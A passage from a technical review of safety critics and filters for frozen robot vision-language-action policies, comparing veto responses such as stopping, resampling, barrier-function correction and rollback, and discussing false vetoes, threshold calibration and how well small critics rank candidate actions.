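Landeg and Tambe (2026), in *If at First You Don't Succeed, Backtrack*, did this for three VLA policies on the LIBERO tasks. They ran each frozen policy thousands of times, labelled every frame with the outcome of its episode, and trained a small network on the policy's internal features to predict failure. SmolVLA, a small policy with 450 million parameters, failed in 3,464 of 20,000 episodes, while the stronger π0.5 failed in 676 of 14,000. Better policies fail less often, so collecting enough failures to train on takes more robot time. Most of these failures are also probably harmless, such as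 a missed grasp. Engineers can stage accidents, as Thananjeyan and colleagues did, but these may look quite different from the policy's own mistakes.

A frozen policy, however, learns nothing from a veto. Recovery RL's task policy did learn from vetoes, because of a small change to its training data. After each veto, the algorithm recorded the action the task policy had proposed, together with the state that the recovery policy's action led to. In this data, reaching for the glass moved the arm away and made no progress, so the task policy learned to propose something else. When Thananjeyan and colleagues removed this relabelling, the robot rarely completed the task. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) likewise trains its task policies with the filter they will have at deployment, so that they learn to avoid unnecessary overrides.

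A frozen VLA policy may therefore keep proposing the same blocked reach past the glass, and will do so indefinitely if it always gives the same output for the same images. Many VLA policies sample their actions at random, which helps a little. If one proposal in ten avoids the glass, the chance that the critic blocks five in a row is still $0.9^5$, or 59%. *SafeLoop* limits such cycles with waiting periods and a cap on how often the arm may return to an earlier waypoint, but deterministic failures can still recur.

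*A Safe Action Is Not Enough* (Nguyen, Zimmer and colleagues, 2026) shows a frozen policy in this kind of loop. A simulated robot looking for an apple repeatedly tried to move forward where it could not, and failed the task with a safety cost of 23. A decoder that considered only the safety of the next move ended the episode early with a cost of 3, also without reaching the apple. The paper's method, which reranks several candidate actions when progress stalls, reached the apple with a cost of 11. This is one selected episode, but it illustrates how a low safety cost can come from ending an episode before the task is complete.

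Nguyen and colleagues use the term "safe dead end" for a move that passes the local safety check but leaves the policy with no chance of finishing the task safely, though another controller might still manage it from the same position. A critic for a frozen policy therefore can't treat every collision-free state as equally good, since that policy has to continue from there.

### Accepting, correcting or replacing an action

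In their master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology and the University of Gothenburg, *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, Chen and Nan (2026) tried to make the veto less blunt. Their critic sits behind a frozen policy and has two output heads. One estimates the risk of a collision from 0 to 1, and the other estimates a softer cost that builds up when the robot is close to an obstacle or heading towards it. The critic's input is the proposed action plus seven to nine numbers, such as the direction to the nearest obstacle and the speed of approach. It learns from a mixture of normal, random and deliberately collision-seeking behaviour.

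At each step, the guardrail works through these checks in order:

1. If the proposed action does not move the robot towards the nearest obstacle, it runs unchanged.
2. If the robot is very close to the obstacle and the collision risk is very high, a recovery network takes over. It adds a limited correction to the proposed action. In the thesis's object manipulation task, this requires a risk of at least 0.97 and a distance under 5 cm.
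3. If the risk is lower but still above a second threshold, the guardrail tries 64 similar actions and refines the best ones. It uses the result only if the estimated collision risk drops by a set margin. A somewhat lower risk also triggers this step if the soft cost is high, as does a large disagreement between two copies of the critic.
4. In all other cases, the proposed action runs.

Chen and Nan tested this on a ball in two simulated mazes, a Panda robot arm reaching past obstacles, and an arm moving an object over a wall in the Meta-World benchmark. They also trained a version of Recovery RL on the mazes and the wall task. Each entry below gives the success rate, including successes with collisions, followed by the share of episodes with a collision.

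| Task | Frozen policy alone | With Recovery RL | With the guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 94.0% / 58.7% | 92.0% / 40.7% | 94.3% / 29.0% |
| Large maze | 82.0% / 65.3% | 77.0% / 69.0% | 81.3% / 41.3% |
| Panda arm | 100% / 70% | not tested | 100% / 0% |
| Object over a wall, threshold 0.5 | 90.0% / 94.0% | 0% / 6.0% | 95.3% / 13.3% |
| Object over a wall, threshold 0.8 | same | 92.0% / 97.3% | same |

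The two thresholds in the table apply only to Recovery RL. The results are clearest on the wall task, where the policy alone succeeded without a collision in only 9 of 150 episodes, compared with 123 with the guardrail. Overall success also rose, because without the guardrail the arm sometimes got stuck against the wall until time ran out. Neither threshold worked well for Recovery RL on this task. At 0.5 the arm hardly ever touched the wall but never finished, and at 0.8 it finished but nearly always hit the wall. Chen and Nan blame the recovery action, which replaces the policy's action entirely and so discards its progress. The frozen policy probably contributed too, since it would have kept returning to the approach that triggered the takeover.

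The guardrail intervened often on the wall task, making an average of 15.8 corrections and 10.8 recovery interventions per episode of about 66 steps. If each intervention covers one step, as in the thesis's example episode, the guardrail changed about 40% of all actions. Both kinds of intervention helped. With recovery alone, 108 of 150 episodes were free of collisions, and adding the small corrections raised this to 130.

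There are reasons to be cautious about these numbers. All the tests were in simulation, with small policies rather than VLA policies, and the simulator supplied exact distances to the obstacles. The Panda and wall results each come from a single training run. The Panda result is also inconsistent with the thesis's own definitions, because Chen and Nan count a clearance of 2 cm or less as a collision but report an average minimum clearance of 13.2 mm with a collision rate of zero.

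Chen and Nan also point out a bias in their own training loop. The critic keeps learning while the guardrail runs, and the guardrail mostly intervenes in dangerous states. When an intervention works, the data contain a dangerous state with no collision after it, so the critic may gradually learn that such states are harmless. They compare this to medicine, where doctors treat mainly high-risk patients, and successful treatment can make the patients' condition look less dangerous than it was. A critic trained only on recordings of the unprotected policy has the opposite problem, the pessimism that Srinivasan and colleagues described. It predicts what would happen if nobody intervened, so it may veto actions that a later correction would have made safe.

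### Most vetoes can be false

A critic that looks accurate can still be wrong in most of its vetoes, because unsafe actions are rare. Suppose 2% of a policy's decisions are unsafe, and the critic catches 90% of those but also flags 5% of the safe ones. In 1,000 decisions, 20 are unsafe and the critic vetoes 18 of them. It also vetoes 49 of the 980 safe ones. The share of vetoes that are false is

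$$\frac{0.98 \times 0.05}{0.98 \times 0.05 + 0.02 \times 0.90} = \frac{0.049}{0.067} \approx 73\%$$

If only 0.2% of decisions were unsafe, the share would rise to 97% with exactly the same critic.

False vetoes also add up over an episode. If the critic wrongly vetoes 5% of safe decisions, an episode with 98 safe decisions has a $0.95^{98}$, or 0.7%, chance of containing no false veto, and the average episode contains about five. To keep the share of affected episodes down to 5%, the critic could flag only about one safe decision in 1,900. These probabilities assume that errors are independent. Consecutive images look alike, however, so false vetoes probably cluster. Fewer episodes would then contain one, but those that do would contain several, and a frozen policy cannot learn to avoid them.

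A higher threshold produces fewer false vetoes but more missed hazards. Suppose raising it lowers the false-flag rate from 5% to 0.5% and the detection rate from 90% to 70%. Then only 26% of vetoes are false, and 39% of episodes contain a false veto, but the critic misses 6 of the 20 unsafe decisions instead of 2.

False vetoes do more harm when the policy is already good. In Landeg and Tambe's formula, interventions change the success rate by $cF - bS$, where $S$ and $F$ are the shares of episodes in which the policy succeeds and fails on its own, $c$ is the share of failures that interventions rescue, and $b$ is the share of successes they spoil. If interventions rescue 30% of failures and spoil 5% of successes, SmolVLA, which succeeds in 61% of episodes on the longest LIBERO tasks, would gain about 9 percentage points. π0.5, which already succeeds in 99.2% of episodes on the object tasks,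 would lose almost 5. Landeg and Tambe's chosen settings fit this pattern, since their system intervenes only when the predicted probability of failure exceeds a threshold between 0.90 and 0.99, depending on the policy.

For a safety critic, the formula accounts only for the downside of intervening. It counts a broken glass and a missed grasp each as one failure, so someone still has to decide how many spoiled tasks are acceptable to avoid one accident.

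### Calibrating the threshold

Calibration sets the threshold using held-out examples. One option is to limit the share of unsafe actions that the critic misses. In *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models*, Mootz, Amani and Akhavian (2026) limit this share to 2% with conformal calibration, a statistical method based on ranking. They scored 598 unsafe actions that the critic had not trained on and set the threshold at the 11th lowest score. A new unsafe action from the same distribution is equally likely to land in any of the 599 positions in the ranking, so the probability that it falls below the threshold is 11/599, or about 1.8%.

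This limit holds even for a poor critic, which refuses more safe actions to meet it. Mootz and colleagues measured this effect in a simulation where a planner steers a ball through a maze with a block in it. The filter brakes whenever it refuses an action. They tested critics that use different image features, including the planner's own and those of a separate encoder trained only to recognise danger.

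| Permitted share of missed hazards | Safe actions refused, planner's features | Safe actions refused, separate encoder |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 66.8% | 28.0% |
| 1% | 40.2% | 20.5% |
| 2% | 30.2% | 16.1% |
| 5% | 19.5% | 11.4% |
| 20% | 4.1% | 4.4% |

Refusing 30% of safe actions makes the planner miss many goals it would otherwise reach. Without a filter, the planner reached 72% of the reachable goals, but 48% of all episodes ended in contact with a wall or the block. At the 2% setting, the filter based on the planner's features cut contacts to 4%, but it also cut goals reached to 39%, mostly because repeated braking left the ball short of its goal. With the separate-encoder filter, the planner reached 72% of goals and made contact in 7% of episodes.

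A strict limit on misses also takes a lot of data. The method needs at least 49 unsafe examples to limit misses to 2%, and at least 999 to limit them to 0.1%. At π0.5's failure rate in Landeg and Tambe's recordings, collecting 999 failures would take more than 20,000 episodes.

The other option is to limit false alarms, which requires only recordings of successful episodes. *Failure Prediction and Classification in Vision-Language-Action Models Via Calibrated Latent Probing* (2026) counts a successful episode as a false alarm if it contains any alarm, so errors do not add up over the episode. One of its calibration methods ranks successful episodes by their highest failure score. With 99 such episodes, setting the threshold just above the fifth-highest of these scores keeps the probability of a false alarm in a new successful episode below 5%. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) varies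 the threshold over the episode because failure scores drift with time even when nothing is wrong.

A limit on false alarms doesn't guarantee that the critic catches any failures. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) says this about its own monitor, and adds that the limit holds on average over many possible calibration sets, so the false alarm rate may exceed it with any single set. The study of calibrated probing also describes a stricter procedure that tests each candidate threshold against a maximum rate of false alarms and a minimum rate of failures detected in time. If no threshold meets both requirements, the procedure returns none, which means that the critic isn't good enough for the job.

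A higher threshold also detects collisions later. With the discount of 0.9 that Chen and Nan used for Recovery RL in the mazes, a collision that is certain to happen in six steps scores 0.53, and one that is certain to happen in two steps scores 0.81. A threshold of 0.5 can therefore give six steps of warning, and a threshold of 0.8 only two. If the robot needs four steps to stop, a threshold of 0.8 detects this collision too late.

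Calibration also can't guarantee equal protection against every hazard. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the filter based on the planner's features missed 1.8% of all unsafe actions, as intended, but 15.3% of those that were unsafe only because of the block. The planner's features contained almost no information about the block, but the overall miss rate stayed low because wall hazards were far more common. Similarly, a robot's filter could meet its 2% limit while missing most of the unsafe actions involving glasses.

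The guarantee also depends on new cases resembling the calibration data. Mootz and colleagues calibrated on random actions and left the planner's own proposals to future work. For a frozen VLA policy, engineers can calibrate on the actions the policy proposes. But each veto moves the robot into situations the unprotected policy would not have reached, and a threshold calibrated on recordings of the unprotected policy has no guarantee there.

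## What the robot does after a veto

After a veto, the system can stop the arm, sample another action from the policy, correct the action using geometry, or move the arm back to an earlier pose. This choice matters a great deal, even when the predictor is the same.

### Stopping

Stopping works well when the hazard goes away by itself. Römer, Balletshofer and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Safe Deployment*, tested it on a robot arm working next to a person, for example sorting red blocks into a box while the person took green ones from the same table. Their filter keeps the arm on the policy's planned path and changes only its speed. It repeatedly checks whether the arm could make its next small movement and still stop before the person's hand could reach it. If not, the arm brakes, then continues once the hand has gone.

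Across three real tasks, the policies succeeded in 80% of runs with this filter and 79% without it. Every run without the filter broke the safety rules at some point, and no run with it did. Success held up partly because the policies received camera images and joint angles but no speeds, so a slowed arm produced much the same inputs as a fast one.

A glass, however, won't move out of the way, and Römer and colleagues leave fixed obstacles to future work. *SafeLoop* tests stopping on π0, the predecessor of π0.5. When the arm halted at every predicted hazard, it almost never finished a task. False alarms probably explain much of this. Without any safety layer, π0 completed 59.4% of its episodes and caused a hazard in at most 51%, so if the predictions had been perfect, at least 8% of episodes would still have succeeded, and probably many more.

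Stopping lowers success much less when the detector raises fewer alarms. The same study also tested *SAFE* (2025), which predicts task failure from a VLA policy's internal features. Stopping on its alarms lowered success only to 56.3%.

Stopping isn't always safe either. *PC-Diffuser* (2026), a planner for self-driving cars, points out that emergency braking can itself be hazardous in dense traffic.

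### Sampling another action

After a veto, the robot can sample another action from the same policy, which may avoid the hazard. On π0, resampling after each alarm gave a success rate of 60.4%, the highest of any method in *SafeLoop*'s tests. It also cut the share of episodes with an object hazard, such as a dropped or toppled object, from 30.2% to 13.5%. But it reduced body hazards, which include collisions and a stuck arm, only from 20.8% to 16.6% of episodes, while moving the arm back to an earlier pose reduced them to 5.2%. *SafeLoop* suggests that once an arm is wedged against something, a new action from the same position may not free it.

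*Detecting Is Not Choosing* (Bolla, 2026) studies the response to a veto separately from the quality of the predictor. Its filter tests each proposed action in an exact copy of the simulation. If π0.5's first proposal is unsafe, the filter tests 15 others and picks the one with the fewest violations. At 106 decisions, all 16 were unsafe. Fresh samples solved only 6% of these, compared with 42% after a brief pause, 66% after holding the arm still and 76% after moving the arm first. Larger batches help little, and often none of 64 samples is safe. Samples drawn from the same policy in the same state apparently tend to share the same flaw.

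Bolla's filter therefore has two scripted fallbacks for these cases. One lifts the hand about 2 cm, and the other also moves it 1.2 cm away from the nearest object that isn't part of the task. On ten long LIBERO tasks, the full filter raised the share of episodes without a violation from 70.5% to 94.0%. Choosing among samples without the fallbacks gave a share 9.5 percentage points lower than the full filter. Using a fallback whenever the first proposal was unsafe, without choosing among samples, gave a share only 3.5 points lower, and that gap could be noise. So most of the benefit came from a small scripted movement. But task success fell from 88.0% to 83.0% with the full filter and by 7 points with the fallbacks alone. A real robot also has no exact simulation for checking whether a lift is safe.

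Some systems act even when every proposed action is vetoed. In *Describe-Then-Act* (2026), the policy proposes five action chunks and a learned model evaluates each one. If none passes, the robot executes one of them anyway so that the control loop never stalls. The veto therefore has no effect when the policy proposes no safe action.

### Correcting the action with geometry

A geometric filter can construct a movement that the policy never proposed, but it needs the obstacle's shape. In AEGIS, the safety layer of Hu and colleagues, a vision-language model names the obstacle, an object detector searches the image for it, and only the highest-scoring match is kept. AEGIS uses depth readings from two viewpoints to turn that part of the image into a 3D point cloud. It then discards the 20% of points farthest from the centre, keeps the largest remaining cluster and fits the smallest ellipsoid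 that encloses it. This removes stray points but can also cut off part of the obstacle, such as the handle of a jug, which Hu and colleagues list among the causes of their remaining collisions.

At every control step, AEGIS then makes the smallest change to the policy's action that respects its control barrier function. Let $h$ be the gap in metres between the obstacle's ellipsoid and the one around the hand. The constraint is

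$$\dot h \ge -10\,h$$

Suppose that the hand can only move along a straight line towards the glass. In the simulator, a command $u$ moves the hand at $0.2u$ metres per second, so the gap changes at $\dot h = -0.2u$. The constraint becomes

$$-0.2\,u \ge -10\,h \quad\Longleftrightarrow\quad u \le 50\,h$$

Suppose the policy keeps commanding $u = 1$, or 20 centimetres per second. At a gap of 4 cm the limit is 2, so the command passes unchanged. At 2 cm the limit is 1, so the command still passes. At 1 cm the limit is 0.5, so the filter halves the command. The controller runs 20 times per second, so the gap shrinks from 4 cm to 3, 2, 1, 0.5 and 0.25 cm over five steps. Without the filter, the hand would touch the glass on the fourth step.

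The example also shows a detail that the formula hides. The guarantee assumes continuous control, while the real controller acts in steps. With a factor of 10 and steps of 0.05 seconds, the hand can close at most half of the gap in one step. A factor of 40 would allow it to close twice the gap, which means hitting the glass. *Your Model Already Knows* deals with this by writing the rule for discrete steps:

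$$h_{t+1} \ge (1-\gamma)\,h_t, \qquad 0 < \gamma \le 1$$

However large the permitted change, the gap then can't become negative in a single step, as long as the filter predicts the movement correctly.

### Getting past the obstacle

In the one-dimensional example, the hand slows down but never gets past the glass. In three dimensions, the filter limits only the part of the movement that closes the gap. If the policy commands 1 towards the glass and 0.3 sideways at a gap of 1 cm, the filter changes this to 0.5 and 0.3. As the hand drifts sideways, the direction to the glass changes, and the hand may be able to get around it.

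If the command points straight at the obstacle, there is no sideways part to keep, and the hand may stop just in front of the obstacle. Control theorists call this resting point an undesired equilibrium. *Control Barrier Function-Based Safety Filters* (2025) derives when these points exist and finds two in a simple example where a point moves freely in a plane. *Dynamic Safety in Complex Environments* (2025) describes the resulting deadlocks as a fundamental limitation of all filters that don't look ahead. The usual solution is a separate planner that steers around places where the robot would get stuck.

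Cui and colleagues look a little further ahead by correcting the whole action chunk at once. Their filter keeps the chunk close to the policy's proposal, keeps the movement smooth, and penalises violations of the safety distance. In a demonstration on a real robot, it guided π0 around a fragile bottle to the goal. Because the filter penalises violations rather than forbidding them, it always has a solution, but it can't strictly guarantee the safety distance.

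### AEGIS's own results

Hu and colleagues tested AEGIS on π0.5 in all 32 SafeLIBERO scenes. The table shows their results when the policy controlled both the hand's position and its rotation. Each row covers 400 episodes per method.

| Task group | Collision-free episodes: π0.5 alone | Collision-free episodes: with AEGIS | Task success: π0.5 alone | Task success: with AEGIS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
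| Spatial | 14.0% | 68.0% | 59.3% | 68.5% |
| Goal | 20.0% | 76.5% | 60.0% | 82.8% |
| Object | 18.0% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 72.5% |
| Long | 16.5% | 59.8% | 54.3% | 46.3% |
| Average | 17.1% | 68.9% | 57.8% | 67.5% |

Success rose on three of the four task groups because collisions often ruined the task. For example, an arm might knock over an obstacle and hide the target object behind it. On the long tasks, success fell by 8 points, probably because more arms failed to get back on course after a detour. With the hand's rotation fixed, the filter did better on the long tasks. Success there rose from 35.8% to 43.8%, and the average share of collision-free episodes rose from 18.7% to 77.9%.

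These figures come from the system's developers, who also designed the benchmark. They report collisions and success separately, so the rate of success without a collision could be anywhere between 36% and 67.5%. They call AEGIS a plug-and-play layer for VLA policies in general, but added it only to versions of π0.5. OpenVLA-OFT, a fine-tuned version of OpenVLA, appears only as an unfiltered baseline. The paper gives OpenVLA-OFT's average collision-free rate as 5.7%, but the four rows average 11.3%. On a real arm, AEGIS avoided obstacles that π0.5 hit, in two tasks with two arrangements each, but the evidence is a video with no trial count.

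The original system is also badly suited to moving obstacles. *Your Model Already Knows* tested an idealised version that received the obstacle's true position at the start of the episode but never updated it. When the obstacle moved for a second and a half, this filter collided in 71% of episodes on average, only slightly less than the 76% for π0.5 alone. A filter that tracked the objects at every step collided in 27%. This second filter identified the object the policy was reaching for from one of π0.5's attention heads, a part of the network that weighs different regions of the image, and treated everything else as an obstacle.

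Moving the arm away from familiar positions can greatly reduce a policy's success rate. Römer and colleagues compared their braking filter with a control barrier function on the real sorting task. The arm succeeded in 80% of runs when it braked along its planned path, and in 43% when the barrier function moved it aside. In the recorded paths, the barrier function pushed the robot's hand into regions that the demonstrations never covered, and the policy often failed to return from them. Waiting is the better response to a person's hand, which soon leaves, but the arm has to go around a glass, and a policy with no training in detours may fail to recover.

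### Moving back to an earlier pose

*SafeLoop* can also respond to hazards that a distance filter misses, such as dropped objects. It adds a hazard predictor and a small controller to a frozen policy, and the controller selects the response.

The predictor is a small trained head on Qwen2.5-VL, a frozen vision-language model with 3 billion parameters. It takes the last three camera frames and joint readings, the instruction, and the policy's proposed action. For body hazards and for object hazards, it estimates the probability that one will occur within a fixed number of steps, $\tau$, and how soon:

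$$\Delta_t = \frac{1}{\tau}\min(t_* - t,\ \tau)$$

Here $t_*$ is the step at which the hazard occurs. If the horizon were 20 steps, a collision five steps away would have a value of 0.25, and no collision within the horizon would have a value of 1. The researchers labelled the training data using the simulator's records of contacts and object movements. They count a missed grasp as a task failure, not a hazard, so the predictor learns about safety rather than general competence.

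The controller is a network with layers only 128 units wide. Once per second, it receives the recent risk estimates and joint positions, along with a few numbers such as how far the episode has progressed, and picks one of three options:

- Continue: the policy's actions run unchanged.
- Record: the system saves the current arm pose as a waypoint.
- Roll back: the arm returns to the saved waypoint with the lowest predicted risk. The policy then receives new images and proposes a new action from there.

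In the bowl task, the controller might save a waypoint while the arm is well clear of the glass. If the predicted risk rises during the reach, the arm returns to that waypoint, and the next proposal may pass the glass on the other side. Before this rollback, the system checks the planned path for collisions. If it finds no valid path or waypoint, it cancels the rollback, and the policy presumably continues.

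The controller learned in simulation, by reinforcement learning on one group of ten tasks. It first imitated a hand-written rule that triggered a rollback when risk was high, and the rule's influence then faded to zero. The reward favoured finished tasks and penalised hazards and unnecessary interventions.

### SafeLoop's results

The simulated tests covered 24 tasks with 16 random seeds each, or 384 episodes per method. Some of the tasks came from a group that the policies had not trained on. For OpenVLA-OFT, the share of episodes with a body hazard fell from 22.9% to 5.7%, while success went from 67.7% to 68.2%, a difference of two episodes. For the stronger π0.5, body hazards fell from 8.3% to 3.6%.

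The most detailed comparison uses π0. In the table, the last column counts how often a hazard began per 1,000 steps of the policy.

| Response to an alarm | Success | Episodes with a body hazard | Episodes with an object hazard | Hazards per 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (π0 alone) | 59.4% | 20.8% | 30.2% | 1.21 |
| Stop (SAFE detector) | 56.3% | 4.7% | 10.7% | 0.25 |
| Backtrack (SAFE detector) | 58.0% | 4.4% | 9.9% | 0.24 |
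| Sample a new action | 60.4% | 16.6% | 13.5% | 0.53 |
| Roll back, fixed thresholds | 58.3% | 7.3% | 8.9% | 0.25 |
| Roll back, learned controller | 59.6% | 5.2% | 6.8% | 0.22 |

Rollback, which moves the arm away from the hazard, cut body hazards to less than a third of the level with resampling. This is the clearest result because both methods used the same predictor. The learned controller's advantage over simpler ways of moving back is much less certain. Backtracking on SAFE's alarms led to slightly fewer body hazards than SafeLoop (about 17 episodes against 20), but also about six fewer successful episodes. SafeLoop did better on object hazards, where the researchers observed that SAFE's score often rose only after the object had fallen, but the gap was only about a dozen episodes out of 384.

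The step limit may also have favoured SafeLoop, since the limit counts the policy's own steps but not SafeLoop's rollbacks. Backtracking with SAFE reportedly used extra steps and sometimes ran out of time.

The predictor depends heavily on its camera input. Success fell to 42.7% without images and to 43.7% with one frame instead of three. A single frame doesn't show how fast the arm is approaching an obstacle.

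It's a little surprising that success hardly changed while hazards became much rarer, since AEGIS raised success on SafeLIBERO by preventing collisions. According to the SafeLoop paper, its system adds no skill, so failures unrelated to hazards remain. Rollbacks may also have rescued some episodes and spoiled about as many others, which the averages would hide.

The real-world tests used a two-arm setup and three tasks (folding cloth, stacking cups and putting a toy in a drawer), with 25 runs per task. The researchers retrained the predictor on labelled images from the real setup and transferred the controller unchanged. Hazards fell by about 78% on average, and success was close to that of the policy alone. This is better evidence than a video, though 25 runs per task are too few to detect a small loss of success.

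### How much a simple retreat achieves

If moving the arm matters most, a scripted retreat might do as well as a learned response. Sheng, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does a Learned Corrector Beat a Simple Retreat?*, tested this with a frozen π0.5 on four simulated two-arm tasks. They measured task success, not safety. Their learned corrector took over for 40 steps when the arm seemed stalled. On a task of hitting a block with a hammer, it raised success by 13.5 points. A script that waited a fixed time and then returned the arm to the pose it held 120 steps earlier raised success by 15.3 points. Pausing, or moving the arm the same way every time, changed success by less than two points.

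Neither the corrector nor the script detectably helped on the other three tasks. On one of them, the retreat may have done harm, since it turned more successes into failures than simply repeating the task would have.

Sheng and colleagues also repeated each episode with no intervention, as a placebo. On the hammer task, 63.5% of the episodes that had failed succeeded with the corrector, but 43.2% succeeded when the policy tried again without it. About two thirds of the apparent rescues may therefore have been luck. Comparing average rates over many episodes, as in SafeLoop, avoids this problem, but averages also vary. In eleven rounds with identical code and scenes, the success rate of π0.5 alone varied by 14.5 points. An apparently unchanged success rate could therefore hide a loss of several points.

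Landeg and Tambe's Backtrack system reverses the arm's recent movements when its detector predicts failure. On the longest LIBERO tasks, it raised success rates by 7.4 points for SmolVLA, 7.1 points for π0-FAST and 1.6 points for π0.5. But when π0.5 retreated at a lower alarm threshold and for up to 150 steps at a time, its success rate was 1.9 points lower than without Backtrack. Landeg and Tambe counted only completed tasks, so it is unclear whether the retreats also prevented accidents.

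### What moving back can't undo

A rollback returns the arm to an earlier pose but doesn't undo other changes, such as a broken glass, so the predictor has to raise the alarm before the accident. The retreat can also cause new damage. Backtrack replays the gripper's commands in reverse along with the arm's movements, so if it retreats past the moment of a grasp, the gripper opens again. That is fine if the bowl it was holding is back on the table, but Landeg and Tambe note that the arm returns only approximately to where it was. They also warn that the reversed movement may push displaced objects further.

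Simulation can hide this limit. SafeLoop's simulated rollbacks normally move the joints back step by step, but when that fails, the software restores a saved state, which no real robot can do. The paper doesn't report how often the software did this.

Rollback also depends on the policy acting differently on the second attempt. When Sheng and colleagues fixed the random numbers that π0.5 uses for sampling, three repeats of 100 episodes gave identical outcomes. Small differences in the arm's pose after a rollback, or changes in the scene, may break such a repetition, but this isn't guaranteed. If the repetition continues, SafeLoop's cap on rollbacks ends the cycle with the task unfinished.

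Finally, *SafeLoop* defines a safe waypoint as a pose whose predicted risk was below a threshold when the system saved it. This doesn't guarantee that the pose is safe now, because the predictor may have been wrong then or the scene may have changed since. If a person has moved a hand to where the arm was ten seconds ago, the waypoint is no longer safe, even though its saved risk score is low.

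## Whether a smaller critic can judge the scene

A safety critic that can overrule a policy has to be right when the two disagree, but the critic is the smaller network and may well be the one that is wrong about the scene. Suppose a robot is putting a plate in a dish rack. The plate has to touch the prongs, so a policy trained on many demonstrations will push it against them. A critic with weaker perception might detect only that the plate is about to hit a metal frame, and veto the movement every time.

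The usual argument for a smaller critic is that predicting a collision is a much narrower job than doing the task. The policy has to interpret the instruction, find the plate, grasp it and carry it to the rack, while the critic only has to predict whether the robot will cause an accident in the next half second. Geometric filters support this argument, since they need little more than positions and shapes. But a critic also has to distinguish the contacts that the task requires from accidental ones.

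### How small the critics really are

Most critics are small heads attached to large networks, so counting only their trained weights understates the capacity available to them. The hazard predictor in *SafeLoop* builds on a model more than six times the size of the whole SmolVLA policy, and the tiny safety head in *SafeDojo* reads from a video model twice the size of the policy. Tayal and Nambi gave their critics different image encoders for different robots.

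| Critic | Trained head | Network that supplies its input | Policy it judges |
|---|---|---|---|
| SafeLoop | Compact head, size not given | Vision-language model, 3 billion parameters | π0, π0.5 or OpenVLA-OFT |
| SafeDojo | 1.0 million parameters | Video model, 14 billion | Version of OpenVLA, 7 billion |
| Tayal and Nambi, wheeled robot | About 0.9 million | Small image encoder, about 4 million | OmniVLA, a navigation policy |
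| Tayal and Nambi, robot arm | Two-layer head | Copy of the policy's own image encoder | OpenVLA-OFT |

SafeDojo's head may benefit less from the video model's 14 billion parameters than the table suggests, because its input looks more like a compressed image than like the result of the model's deeper processing. That input is a grid of 16 by 16 positions with 48 numbers each, for two moments in time. Tayal and Nambi's wheeled-robot critic is small when it runs, but an 8-billion-parameter vision-language model supplied its training labels.

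Comparing sizes therefore can't show whether a critic is good enough to overrule a policy. That requires testing its judgements against what would have happened, as Bolla did in November 2026.

### An exact simulator as the critic

Bolla's filter checks up to 16 of the policy's proposals in an exact copy of the simulation and can fall back on a scripted lift. It is a reference point for learned critics because no learned model could predict the outcomes of the same proposals more accurately.

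An episode counts as unsafe if the robot does any of the following:

- moves an object that isn't part of the task by more than 5 mm,
- causes a contact force above 200 newtons,
- collides with itself,
- tilts a carried object by more than 15 degrees (30 degrees on the long tasks).

On LIBERO and LIBERO-Plus, a version of LIBERO with altered scenes, the filter raised the share of safe episodes for three policies by 11.5 to 25.7 percentage points. For π0-FAST on the long tasks, for example, the share rose from 40.4% to 63.4%. On three kitchen tasks from the RoboCasa benchmark, the gain was 30.8 points, but most of it came from one coffee mug task that π0.5 rarely completed.

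The filter achieved this while departing from π0.5's first proposal at only 3.6% of decisions on the short LIBERO tasks and 4.9% on the long ones. On the long tasks, the share of episodes that were both safe and successful rose from 62.0% to 81.5%. So an external check on a frozen policy can work very well when the check's predictions are perfect.

### Detecting danger and ranking actions

Bolla used the simulator to label all 16 candidate chunks at each of 46,202 decisions, about 739,000 chunks in total, and trained six critics on this data to see how close a learned critic could come. Five received the candidate chunk along with exact object positions, the policy's internal features or camera images. The sixth, a control, received the state of the scene but no action.

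Bolla then measured pooled AUROC, which compares unsafe and safe candidates from anywhere in the test data, and within-decision AUROC, which compares only those that the policy proposed at the same moment. A filter that picks among proposals depends on within-decision AUROC, which can differ greatly from pooled AUROC.

Suppose the test data contain only two decisions. In one, the hand is far from the glass and all 16 candidates are safe. In the other, the hand is right next to the glass and 12 of the 16 candidates would hit it. A critic that ignores the action scores every candidate 0.1 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. There are 12 unsafe and 20 safe candidates, so 240 pairs to compare. The critic orders 192 of them correctly, and the other 48 are ties, which count half:

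$$\text{pooled AUROC} = \frac{192 + 0.5 \times 48}{240} = 0.90$$

Next to the glass, however, the critic gives all 16 candidates the same score, so its within-decision AUROC is 0.5. Although the critic looks excellent, it can't help the robot choose among them.

Bolla's critics came out much like this.

| Model | Pooled AUROC | Within-decision AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Five critics that receive the action | 0.778 to 0.864 | 0.551 to 0.560 |
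| Critic that receives only the state | 0.864 | 0.5 by construction |
| Learned model of object movement | Not given | 0.571 |
| World model on general-purpose image features | Not given | 0.45 and 0.46 on two task groups |

The critic that was not given the action detected danger as well as the best of the others. A high pooled score thus mostly reflects how dangerous the situation is, and only slightly which action is safe. Even the critic given the exact position of every object ranked candidate actions barely better than chance, so poor perception can't fully explain the weak ranking.

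Models that predict the future explicitly did no better. Cosmos Policy, a robot policy that also generates video of what will happen next, predicted the final positions of disturbed objects with a median error of 6.5 mm. Assuming that nothing moves gave an error of 5.8 mm.

The ranking has some value. At test decisions where the policy's first proposal was unsafe but a safe one existed, the best critic picked a safe candidate 56% of the time, compared with 39% for a random pick. An exact simulator would have picked a safe one every time.

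### Why ranking is so hard

One reason is a shortage of informative data. A critic can learn to rank candidates only from decisions that include both safe and unsafe ones, and just 1,641 of the 46,202 training decisions (3.6%) did. When all 16 candidates are safe, or all 16 are unsafe, the labels don't distinguish between them. Neither giving the mixed decisions more weight in training nor using a loss designed for ranking measurably helped. Training on all the mixed decisions instead of a quarter of them improved the ranking slightly, so a much larger collection might still help. All the training data also came from one policy.

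The other reason is precision. Candidates from one moment cover the same half second of movement and often differ only slightly, and a 5 mm limit determines whether a nudged object counts as disturbed. Bolla tested the effect of imprecision by adding random errors to the object positions in the exact simulator. With a median error of 2.35 mm, the simulator still detected unsafe first proposals well, with an AUROC of 0.95. But it then picked a safe alternative in only 61% of cases, down from 100%, compared with 28% for random picks. The selection results rest on few decisions, in some cases only 12 or 18, so the exact thresholds are uncertain.

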